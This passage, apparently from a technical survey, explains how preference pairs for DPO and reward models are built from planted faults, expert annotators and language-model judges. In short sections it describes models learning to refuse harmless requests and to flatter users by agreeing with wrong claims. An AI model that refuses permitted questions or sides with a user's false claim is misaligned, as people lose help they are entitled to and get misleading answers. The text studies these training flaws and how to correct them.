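The rejected responses are also just the student's usual answers, which may have nothing wrong with them. According to Pan and colleagues' result on random samples from the model, such pairs mainly teach a model to imitate the chosen responses. Maiya and colleagues also add an explicit imitation term to the loss.

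Their training made different models more alike. They ranked about 150 traits by how readily each of three models adopted them, and the average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training. But the training included a stage of supervised fine-tuning after DPO, so the increase can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

When the fault occurs naturally, developers can look for it in existing conversations. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to the same impossible number puzzle, after a user had repeatedly rejected the model's answers. Only 42% of the chosen replies had a frustration score of 0. The other 58% scored 1, so the chosen replies in those pairs were less frustrated than the rejected ones but still showed some frustration.

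### Wrong answers that a check can find

If an answer can be checked, developers don't need to invent a fault. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge, from screenshots taken before and after an action on a phone, whether the action was a valid step in the user's task. People had checked and corrected the verdicts in the 880 training cases.

For each case, the model wrote five responses, each with an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict. Responses with the correct verdict could be chosen and those with the wrong verdict rejected. After removing duplicates and badly formatted responses, the researchers kept at most two rejected responses per case and paired each with a correct one, which left 559 pairs. Cases where all five verdicts agreed gave no pairs, so the data came only from cases the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

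These rejected responses are clearly undesirable by a stated standard, and they are the model's own mistakes. But the check covers only the last word of each response, so one that reaches the right verdict through a wrong explanation can still be chosen. Training then makes the wrong explanation more likely too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and did not score the explanations separately.

### The DCRM measure

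These methods mostly aim for a large difference in quality and a small difference in everything else. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned this aim into a number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents the wanted difference and the denominator represents the total difference.

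This illustration uses the Bradley-Terry scores from the missed-dose example and counts edits in words instead of tokens. The log-probability differences are made up.

| Rejected response | Reward difference | Edits | Log-probability difference | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Clumsy | 1 | 25 | 5 | 0.007 |
| (b) Dangerous | 3 | 20 | 5 | 0.017 |
| (c) Gibberish | 6 | 24 | 60 | 0.006 |

The gibberish has the largest reward difference but the lowest DCRM, partly because it is so improbable and partly because DCRM's numerator cannot exceed 0.5.

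Huang and Goyal trained models on many sets of pairs and compared each set's average DCRM with the gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, versus 0.43 for the reward difference alone. They then used DCRM to choose new pairs from existing pools of responses. The table shows the win rates for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which started at 14.2%.

| Source of the responses | Original pairs | Pairs with the highest DCRM |
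|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The researchers point out that the last comparison is not quite fair, because the original pairs used only one response from each model while the new ones came from a larger pool. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, new pairs made from the model's own responses made almost no difference (22.4% both times).

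The reward difference is the essential part of the formula. Without it, Llama 2's win rate was only 14.8%, since a model often learns nothing useful from the most similar pairs. Leaving out the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0%, but results on two other benchmarks got worse. Counting raw edits also favours short responses. The measure does not identify the fault either, so two responses that differ in politeness can score as high as two that differ in whether they recommend an overdose.

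### Refusals and harmful answers

In the basic pair for safety training, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected response complies with it. The two differ on a clear standard. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on the subset with more of these pairs raised the refusal rate.

If the chosen response is always a refusal, a model can lower its loss by refusing more often, whatever the request. Asked about the missed dose, it might reply that it can't discuss medicines, without telling the user whether to take two tablets.

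Opposite pairs, in which the request is harmless, a helpful answer is chosen and a refusal is rejected, discourage the model from refusing regardless of the request. Suppose a dataset has 900 pairs in which the refusal is chosen and 100 in which it is rejected. A model that always favored the refusal would be right 90% of the time. With 500 pairs of each kind, it would be right half the time, and it could lower its loss only by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

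The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones. For example, "How can I hide a tablet in my dog's food?" is a good match for the same question about a colleague's lunch. If all the harmless requests were about gardening, the model could learn to refuse anything that mentions tablets.

This argument is based on how the loss works and does not establish the best proportion of opposite pairs. Measuring harmlessness alone would miss needless refusals. Yang and colleagues also had people rate helpfulness on their harmlessness prompts. On a scale of 1 to 8, their model scored 5.4 for harmlessness and 5.3 for helpfulness, compared with 3.6 and 3.7 for the untrained model. Needless refusals would have lowered the helpfulness rating, though the study did not count them separately.

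The phone study measured a similar trade-off in 2026, with rejected actions in place of refused requests. On a separate test, GPT-5.2 caught 95.1% of invalid steps but accepted only 51.4% of valid ones. Guo and colleagues' starting model caught 81.0% and accepted 67.1%. After training on both valid and invalid cases, it caught 76.1% and accepted 86.8%. An earlier reinforcement-learning stage had penalised rejecting a valid step more heavily than accepting an invalid one, and the researchers did not test the DPO stage on its own, so we cannot say how much the pairs contributed.

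Pairs in which both responses refuse can also teach a model how to refuse, rather than whether to. In the study by Maiya and colleagues, when a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama model just declines, while the versions with a caring or protective character decline and also suggest healthier options or seeing a doctor.

### Convincing and obvious faults

Someone who knows little about medicines could believe the dangerous answer, (b), but nobody would act on the gibberish, (c). Rao and colleagues came closest to testing which kind of fault a model learns more from. They asked for rewrites with different amounts of error, used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to score a sample of them, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set.

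| Errors in the rejected response | Judge's score | Benchmark average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 7.30 | 66.4 |
| A moderate number | 7.05 | 67.4 |
| Many | 6.51 | 68.5 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 3.46 | 64.4 |

The average was 64.3 before training, so training with answers that were almost entirely wrong barely improved the model overall. Below that level of error, answers with more errors gave better results. This favours (b) over (c) and fits the finding by Xiao and colleagues that the worst of several hundred samples work poorly as rejected responses.

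But the experiment varied the number of errors, not how convincing they were. The dangerous answer, which has a single error with serious consequences, does not clearly belong in any row. The averages also hide a drop in the GSM8K score at every level of error.

Much of the case for making faults convincing still rests on design choices rather than test results. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* uses prompts for a high-quality response that subtly breaks its criteria, and the rejected responses in the medical pairs are meant to be only marginally wrong.

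Subtle faults also increase the risk that training makes both responses less likely, because the two are so similar. Xu and colleagues therefore added an imitation loss that applied whenever a correct response became less likely than it was at the start. This raised the MATH score by only about half a point. They also found that using more than one damaged step per problem made Qwen2-7B worse.

Obvious faults can still be worth including if the model produces them, which may be why DharmaOCR kept degenerate text among its rejected responses.

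## Collecting pairs from expert annotators

Developers know in advance which response to reject if they planted a fault in it, but when two models answer the same prompt, someone has to judge which answer is better. Experts can catch mistakes that other people miss, but most projects record only which response the experts preferred, and perhaps by how much. These records don't show whether the other response was unacceptable, and a single final label can also hide disagreement among the experts.

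### One pair from prompt to label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how people labelled the roughly 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions did the labelling. Annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject to judge science and technology prompts, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the relevant language to judge non-English text. The software engineers labelled 8,857 pairs.

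The researchers took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and removed the unsafe ones. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Any such project has to vary the order of the responses, because if annotators tended to favour the first one, that would bias the labels. Here the average rating was almost exactly zero on a scale from −3 to 3, so neither position had a clear advantage.

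One example in the project's guidelines uses the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024". Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. Response 2 names England but gets the date and city right.

An annotator first decides whether to skip the prompt. Annotators must skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the missed-dose question would not get a label in this project. For other prompts, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes for faults such as missing information. Annotators may use a search engine but not a language model.

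The annotator then marks one response as slightly better, better or much better, or marks neither as valid, and gives a reason in 10 to 50 words. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks about a winner. Response 1 is better even though it contains two mistakes and Response 2 only one, because Response 1 gets the winner right. If two responses seem tied, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one.

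Three to five people score each pair independently. Suppose five annotators give the football pair −3, −2, −2, 1 and 3, where negative numbers favour Response 1. The researchers keep the three closest scores (−3, −2 and −2) and round their average to −2, so the final label is "better" and doesn't reflect the two annotators who preferred Response 2. The researchers discard a pair if the three closest scores are more than 2 points apart, or if any annotator marked neither response as valid. They also exclude pairs with a final score of 0 from reward-model training.

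This filter makes agreement look higher than it was in the raw judgments. The finished dataset has a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The version of kappa used here penalises large disagreements most. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used unfiltered judgments and found only 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 0.27 for MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair. A later set of HelpSteer2 preferences reached 0.88 after filtering, but its annotators compared the responses directly instead of scoring each one, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

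HelpSteer3-Preference required at least three judgments for every pair, more than 121,000 in total, each with a written reason. Two companies supplied the annotators. Wang and colleagues report that one bases pay partly on skills and local living costs and the other pays at least the local minimum wage, but they give no price per pair.

### What different kinds of judgment record

Suppose an expert compares the pharmacist advice about the missed dose with the clumsy answer, and then with the dangerous one. This is what four kinds of judgment might record:

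| Kind of judgment | Against the clumsy answer | Against the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pharmacist advice preferred | Pharmacist advice preferred |
| Graded preference | Slightly better | Significantly better |
| Separate safety ratings, −2 to 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and −2 |
| Editing the weaker answer | Rewords the sentences | Reverses the advice |

A forced choice between two responses records a narrow preference the same way as a strong one. Having annotators also grade the preference shows how much worse they found the rejected response. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose between two responses, and grade the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.

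The grades were a good indicator of how predictable a label was. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and tested each on new pairs from its own category.

| Annotator's grade | Safety model correct | Helpfulness model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

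At the lowest grade, both models did little better than guessing. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different.

Meta used the grades in training too. It subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores, so the loss became $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$, with a larger $m$ for a stronger preference. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. It still used the grades to filter the data, keeping only pairs in which the chosen response was graded better or significantly better.

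Such a filter selects pairs with a wide gap, but the rejected response in such a pair doesn't necessarily fail a standard. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, "much better" applies when one answer is right and the other contains a major mistake, but also when two answers differ greatly in readability. Grading habits also vary. Annotators from one company mostly gave firm verdicts and those from the other mostly gave cautious ones, although the second group may have had easier prompts.

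For its safety data, Meta recorded separately whether each response was safe, and left out pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In only 18% of the remaining pairs was the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, and both were unsafe in 35%.

Separate ratings can reveal the same thing for any standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used a platform where more than 736 clinicians compared medical answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote each one. The clinicians also rated each answer from −2 to 2 on several criteria, where −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician chose an answer and rated both.

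| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

In about a fifth of the comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. That seems too strong as a claim about individual pairs, since clinicians very rarely chose the answer they considered less safe, and it is reasonable to pick the clearer of two equally safe answers. But anyone who builds pairs from the choices alone cannot tell which pairs contrast a safe answer with a harmful one. With the ratings, a developer could keep only pairs in which the chosen answer passes and the rejected one scores −1 or lower.

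Editing shows most directly what an annotator thought was wrong with a response. For some Llama 3 prompts, annotators improved the response they had just chosen, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. This produced a ranking of three responses: edited, chosen and rejected. The chosen response ranks below the edited one but above the rejected one, so losing to an edited version does not make a response undesirable. Whether it is undesirable depends on what the annotator changed. If an annotator changes "yes" to "no" in an answer about overdoses, the original failed a standard, whereas a smoother sentence suggests only that the original ranked lower.

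### Experts and crowd workers on the same pairs

General projects may exclude medical questions altogether, so developers need separate experts for pairs about overdoses. Some developers use experts' writing without asking them to compare responses. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), the chosen response is a physician's real reply to a patient, and the rejected one comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model asked to answer as a non-expert. The developers discard pairs whose responses are too similar in meaning. The labels are cheap, but they depend on who wrote each response, since no physician checks whether the rejected one is worse. A model trained on these pairs could also learn to tell a physician's writing from Llama's instead of good advice from bad.

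MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts and crowd workers because two people from each group judged each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines the experts as annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties as a separate verdict. To compare the groups without having to break such splits, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

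This does not show that experts judge differently as a group. Suppose all annotators, expert or not, independently favour the same response 80% of the time. Two experts and two crowd workers would then sometimes land on opposite sides by chance. Among pairs on which both groups were unanimous, this would happen about 11% of the time:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^2} \approx 0.11.$$

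The groups could therefore have picked opposite winners because of ordinary differences between individuals. Jha's figures don't show which group was right, but they suggest that one expert's verdict on an open-ended question is a weak basis for a label.

The case for expertise is stronger when the fault is one a person can check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers mark errors in texts written by language models, then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors and many places where a text misrepresented the information in the request. The researchers were not perfectly neutral judges, but they took more time than the crowd workers.

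Qualifications don't guarantee careful work, so many projects test their annotators first. For a Polish dataset, *PLLuM* (2025) had applicants rate responses, correct flawed ones and write better answers, then ran a pilot round on 100 examples with known labels. Hosking and colleagues planted responses to a different prompt among the real ones, and annotators rated these lower more than 97% of the time. This check catches annotators who aren't reading, but someone could pass it and still miss a factual error such as a wrong drug dose.

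For some of the largest datasets, outsiders cannot check any of this. Meta described testing the reading, writing and judgment of the people who wrote its Llama 2 demonstrations. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether the people who compared responses took the same tests, and that Meta did not publish their number or demographics.

### Error and real disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise and signal in annotators' disagreements. Noise comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, as when an annotator overlooks the word "yes" in the dangerous answer. Developers can reduce it by correcting mistakes and improving the guidelines. Signal arises when the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. Two annotators may both read the pharmacist advice carefully and still disagree about whether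 it should include a full explanation, and a third opinion would not make either of them wrong.

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, not counting pairs that annotators rated only as ties or slight preferences. The table shows the main causes, and one disagreement can have several.

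| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |

Annotators can miss an error or disagree about how serious it is, so closer checking would help most with the pairs in the fifth row. Most of the other disagreements arise because annotators want different things from a response or read the prompt differently. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

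When a pair is meant to teach a standard, why annotators disagree matters more than how often they agree. Annotators who disagree about formatting may still all agree that neither answer is dangerous. If they disagree about whether to answer or refuse, they disagree about the standard itself, and the developers have to settle the question by writing a clearer rule.

Majority voting hides these differences, because a three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote produce the same pair. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels predicted clear winners even for pairs that had divided the annotators. Using the difference between a model's scores for the two responses to identify divisive pairs worked slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual verdict did not solve the problem, but a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, instead of a single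 number, helped. On MultiPref, it identified divisive pairs better than chance and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard model (66% of the time).

The result of a vote also depends on who the annotators are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that people with relevant experience, such as older adults judging statements about ageing, may be so rare among crowd workers that the majority always outvotes them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, about 57% of the annotators for general prompts were in the United States and 17% in Britain, so a view common elsewhere would seldom win.

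One alternative is to give some annotators more weight than others. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators during training, and reports better results than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The method rated most annotators as reliable and gave a smaller group less weight. But an annotator who often disagrees with the rest may be careless or hold a minority view, and agreement alone cannot distinguish the two.

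### Preferences for agreement and confidence

Annotators can also agree because they share a bias. Unlike random errors, a shared bias does not average out with more votes.

One such bias is a preference for responses that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured it in three datasets of human comparisons. They selected conversations in which the user made a claim, and a language model graded how much each response agreed with that claim.

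| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equally | Less | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of this preference is harmless, because a good response should agree with a user who is right. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in the first two datasets and 4.1 in the third. The preference is more worrying when a claim deserves correction. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF annotators by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

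Even a modest preference can have a large effect in training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won about 1.4 times as often as it lost. If the responses were otherwise equal, a model at the exact DPO optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the more agreeable one about 35 times as often as the other, though real training stops well short of that optimum.

The three datasets differ in their annotators, prompts and instructions, so it is hard to say why Community Alignment shows so little of the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters who do not share the user's belief may still favour answers that feel supportive. If raters also favour answers that agree with them, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in Llama 2. Having someone else judge the responses, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, might then reduce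 it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the agreeing response is chosen for valid and for invalid claims, and then rebalancing the data. Making agreement equally common among chosen and rejected responses would not be enough, because a model could still agree with the wrong claims. As with refusals, the data needs opposite pairs. The chosen response should disagree with a user who wrongly insists that two tablets are safe, and agree with a user who rightly says that two would be too many. The rejected response should do the opposite in each case.

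People also tend to trust confident writing. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then showed crowd workers the answers but not the instructions. The workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. How assertive an answer seemed also correlated with its overall quality rating, at 0.68. This correlation alone does not prove a bias, since better answers may sound more confident, but the missed errors are harder to explain without one. The study used models from 2023, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

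Good presentation may sway even experts. In a study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians tended to choose longer answers, and length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The study calls the first group "surface" features, but the label does not fit completeness very well, since leaving a warning out of a medical answer can be dangerous. The two groups also overlap heavily, so the comparison cannot show which group drove the choices.

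Asking for separate ratings helps only partly, because an annotator's overall impression can affect each one. When Hosking and colleagues showed annotators a response that belonged to a different prompt, the annotators rated it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. It is safer to have someone verify the facts against a source before anyone compares the answers. Developers can also match the two responses in tone and length, as with the pharmacist advice and the dangerous answer, so that neither gains an advantage by sounding more confident.

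## Collecting pairs from language-model judges

Human judgments are slow to collect, and even experts often disagree about open-ended answers. Many developers therefore use a language model, called a judge, to score or compare the responses. According to Geng and colleagues, judging the roughly 271,000 pairs for one of the Tülu 3 models cost about $10,000, or less than 4 cents a pair.

Developers who use a language model as a judge have to choose the model, the prompt, and which responses to pair. In the experiments below, the choice of responses made the biggest difference.

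### The UltraFeedback pipeline

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later pipelines. Its 63,967 prompts came from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of 17 wrote one response each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, and it included several sizes of the same model family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to make the responses more varied.

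GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses at once, with a description of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for every score. These made-up scores show how the missed-dose question might turn out:

| Answer | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
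| Pharmacist advice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Clumsy answer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" and nothing else | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Dangerous answer | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |

Developers usually turn such scores into a pair by choosing the response with the highest average and rejecting one of the others at random. Here, that gives a one-in-three chance of a pair that teaches the model about overdoses. Rejecting the response with the lowest average would not guarantee such a pair, because the unhelpful answer and the dangerous one tie for the lowest average. Their truthfulness scores differ, but the averages don't show this. A developer who wanted a pair about overdoses could require a truthfulness score of at least 4 for the chosen response and at most 2 for the rejected one.

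### How later developers changed it

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge. It produced 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, some of which include a response from the model being trained. Results improved when the developers added new prompts, but not when they added more pairs for the same prompts. For example, they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from its four responses per prompt, but average performance stayed about the same.

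The developers also found that the highest-scoring response can still break explicit instructions. They built more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with explicit constraints, then ran a program to check whether each chosen response met them. Only about 26,000 pairs passed. In the others, GPT-4o had apparently given its highest score to a response that broke the instructions, perhaps because all four responses did. Adding the checked pairs raised the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, by only 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average, so they used unchecked pairs in the final dataset.

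Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, placed stricter limits on the pairs. They set aside a tenth of their SFT prompts for preference training and added prompts that an earlier model had answered badly. Several outside models answered each prompt once, and the TeleChat models answered it several times. A program scored the answers it could check, as in mathematics or coding. A judge rated answers to open-ended prompts from 0 to 10.

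The chosen response had to have the highest score, and that score had to be at least 8. The rejected response had to come from a TeleChat model, so that the model would learn from its own mistakes. It also had to score at least 2 points lower than the chosen one, because a judge's scores are too unstable for smaller differences to mean much. These rules left 98,273 pairs. The developers trained this way for three rounds, collecting new pairs from the latest models each time.

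The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a pipeline in which the model being trained writes all the responses and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judges them. The developers ruled out OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama as judges because their terms restrict the use of their outputs or might conflict with an open release. They instructed the judge to focus on the final answer and not to penalise differences in reasoning length.

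| | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 | TeleChat2 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | 4 of 17 models | 4 models, sometimes including the one in training | Outside models and TeleChat models | The model in training, 4 times |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | A language model, or a program | gpt-oss-120b |
| Minimum chosen score | None | None | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Rejected response | Random, from the other three | Random, from those with lower scores | From a TeleChat model, at least 2 points lower | The lowest, at least 2 points lower |

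None of these pipelines sets a maximum score for the rejected response. TeleChat2's rules allow a pair scored 10 and 8, in which the rejected response is good enough to be chosen in another pair. For safety prompts, LLM-jp-4's judge uses a scale from 1 to 5, and the best response must score at least 4 and lead by at least 1 point. A response that scores 4 can therefore be rejected in favor of one that scores 5, even if both are safe. A maximum score would be easy to add, and on a safety scale it would come close to requiring the rejected response to be clearly undesirable.

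### How to question the judge

In *AIR*, He and colleagues compared six ways of asking a judge model for scores. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored four responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the scores to build pairs for training Tülu-3-8B-SFT. When the judge was given two responses together, the researchers had it score them in both orders and averaged the results to even out any preference for one position.

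| What the judge saw and wrote | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One response, score only | 43.45 |
| Two responses, scores only | 41.47 |
| Two responses, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two responses, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two responses, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two responses, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

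Scoring one response at a time gave the best results on all five benchmarks. Explanations and general guidelines made little difference. Detailed guidelines, which a language model wrote for each type of task, lowered the average by 0.9. He et al. conclude that simple instructions work best, but they tested guidelines only with judges given two responses at once, so we can't tell whether guidelines would help a judge that scores one response at a time. The benchmarks also measure general ability. If a pair is meant to teach a particular standard, the judge has to be given that standard.

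Cui and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2023. They trained one reward model on GPT-4's scores for separate aspects, given with all four responses in view, and another on its overall scores, given one response at a time. They also trained both models on other public datasets. The first predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. About three quarters of the difference came from one of the four test sets. The two methods differed in the number of responses shown and the detail of the scores, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. The gap of about 1 point is also weaker evidence than the 2-point gap between single and paired scoring in *AIR*, although *AIR* measured the performance of a model trained with DPO rather than the accuracy of a reward model.

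When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect its choice. *FinTrace* (2026), on financial tasks in which a model calls external tools, describes putting the responses in random order. The example in NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* keeps the order fixed. One model answers each prompt twice, and the answer generated with more randomness always appears first. If the judge tended to favour the first position, the pairs would teach the model to prefer more random answers. Swapping the order at random would prevent this without extra computation.

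Repeating the judgment made the results worse in *AIR*, even though it seems like an obvious way to make scores more reliable. Taking the judge's single most likely score gave average results 1.9 points higher than averaging five randomly sampled scores, and 1.4 points higher than weighting every possible score by its probability. He and colleagues suggest that sampling adds noise, which is an odd explanation because averaging five scores should remove most of that noise.

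Near ties may be a better explanation. Suppose a judge's most likely score is 8 for each of two good answers, so they tie and can't form a pair. Averaging five sampled scores might instead give 7.8 for the first and 7.6 for the second, and a rule that accepts any difference would label the second as rejected. Whole-number scores would thus filter out the closest pairs by accident. Requiring a minimum gap, as TeleChat2 does, would test this explanation by removing such pairs under every scoring method.

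The judge can also be a classifier reward model, which outputs a number directly instead of writing text. He et al. compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with one of these, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The classifier scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better of two responses, while Llama scored 84.0. But training on pairs labelled by Llama produced a model that scored 1.4 points higher on average, so a judge's higher test score doesn't guarantee better training data.

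The choice of judge seems to matter little among capable general models. Tülu 3 compared five judges by having each label the same responses to 10,000 prompts and training a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval, where scores ranged from 18.6 to 21.5.

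### Labelling without a judge

Developers sometimes know enough about where the responses came from to label pairs without a judge. Geng and colleagues, for example, always treated the larger model's answer as better. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 80.5% of the time and worked about as well in training on average. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), but a lower one on competition mathematics (40.6 against 42.6).

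The rule works only when one model is reliably better than the other. It can't rank two answers from the same model or detect when the smaller model is right. If the larger model recommended two tablets and the smaller one advised against it, the dangerous answer would become the chosen response.

A reference answer can also replace a judge. *TOUMAII* (2026) presents a dataset of 4.5 million pairs for tool calling. The chosen response is always the reference, and the rejected one is a model's response that differs from it. This method can reject a correct response that is worded differently, so the developers removed pairs in which the chosen tool call contained long passages of text. They also confirmed that every chosen response had the highest possible reward, but this result was guaranteed because the reward measures agreement with the reference.

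*FinTrace* also started from references but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each one with the trained model's attempt, keeping a pair only if the judge preferred the reference. This removes pairs in which the attempt was just as good, but it also removes pairs in which the attempt was better. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the latter would have let the model learn from its better attempts.

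### Which responses to judge

Most pipelines have a judge score several responses per prompt and then use only two of them. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tried to pick the two before the judge scored them. They collected responses from 30 models for each UltraFeedback prompt. A group of small neural networks predicted each response's score, and the spread of their predictions measured how uncertain the score was. The researchers used these predictions to select two responses, had a judge score both, and updated the networks after each batch.

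They propose two rules for selecting pairs with a wide gap between their scores. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every response and takes the response with the highest, then draws new scores and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB takes the pair whose gap could be largest, given the uncertainty in the scores. The table compares both rules with simpler ones. Each set of pairs was used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

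| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain from DPO (points) | Reward model's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four over a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best over worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| 32-billion Qwen 3 model over 0.6-billion one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The usual UltraFeedback rule did slightly worse than picking two responses at random, while DRTS beat the usual rule by 9 points with half as many judgments. Changing the judge's instructions in *AIR* moved the average by about 3 points, and changing the judge for Tülu 3 moved the average by less than 1. The benchmarks differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but switching to DRTS had a much larger effect than changing the judge or its instructions.

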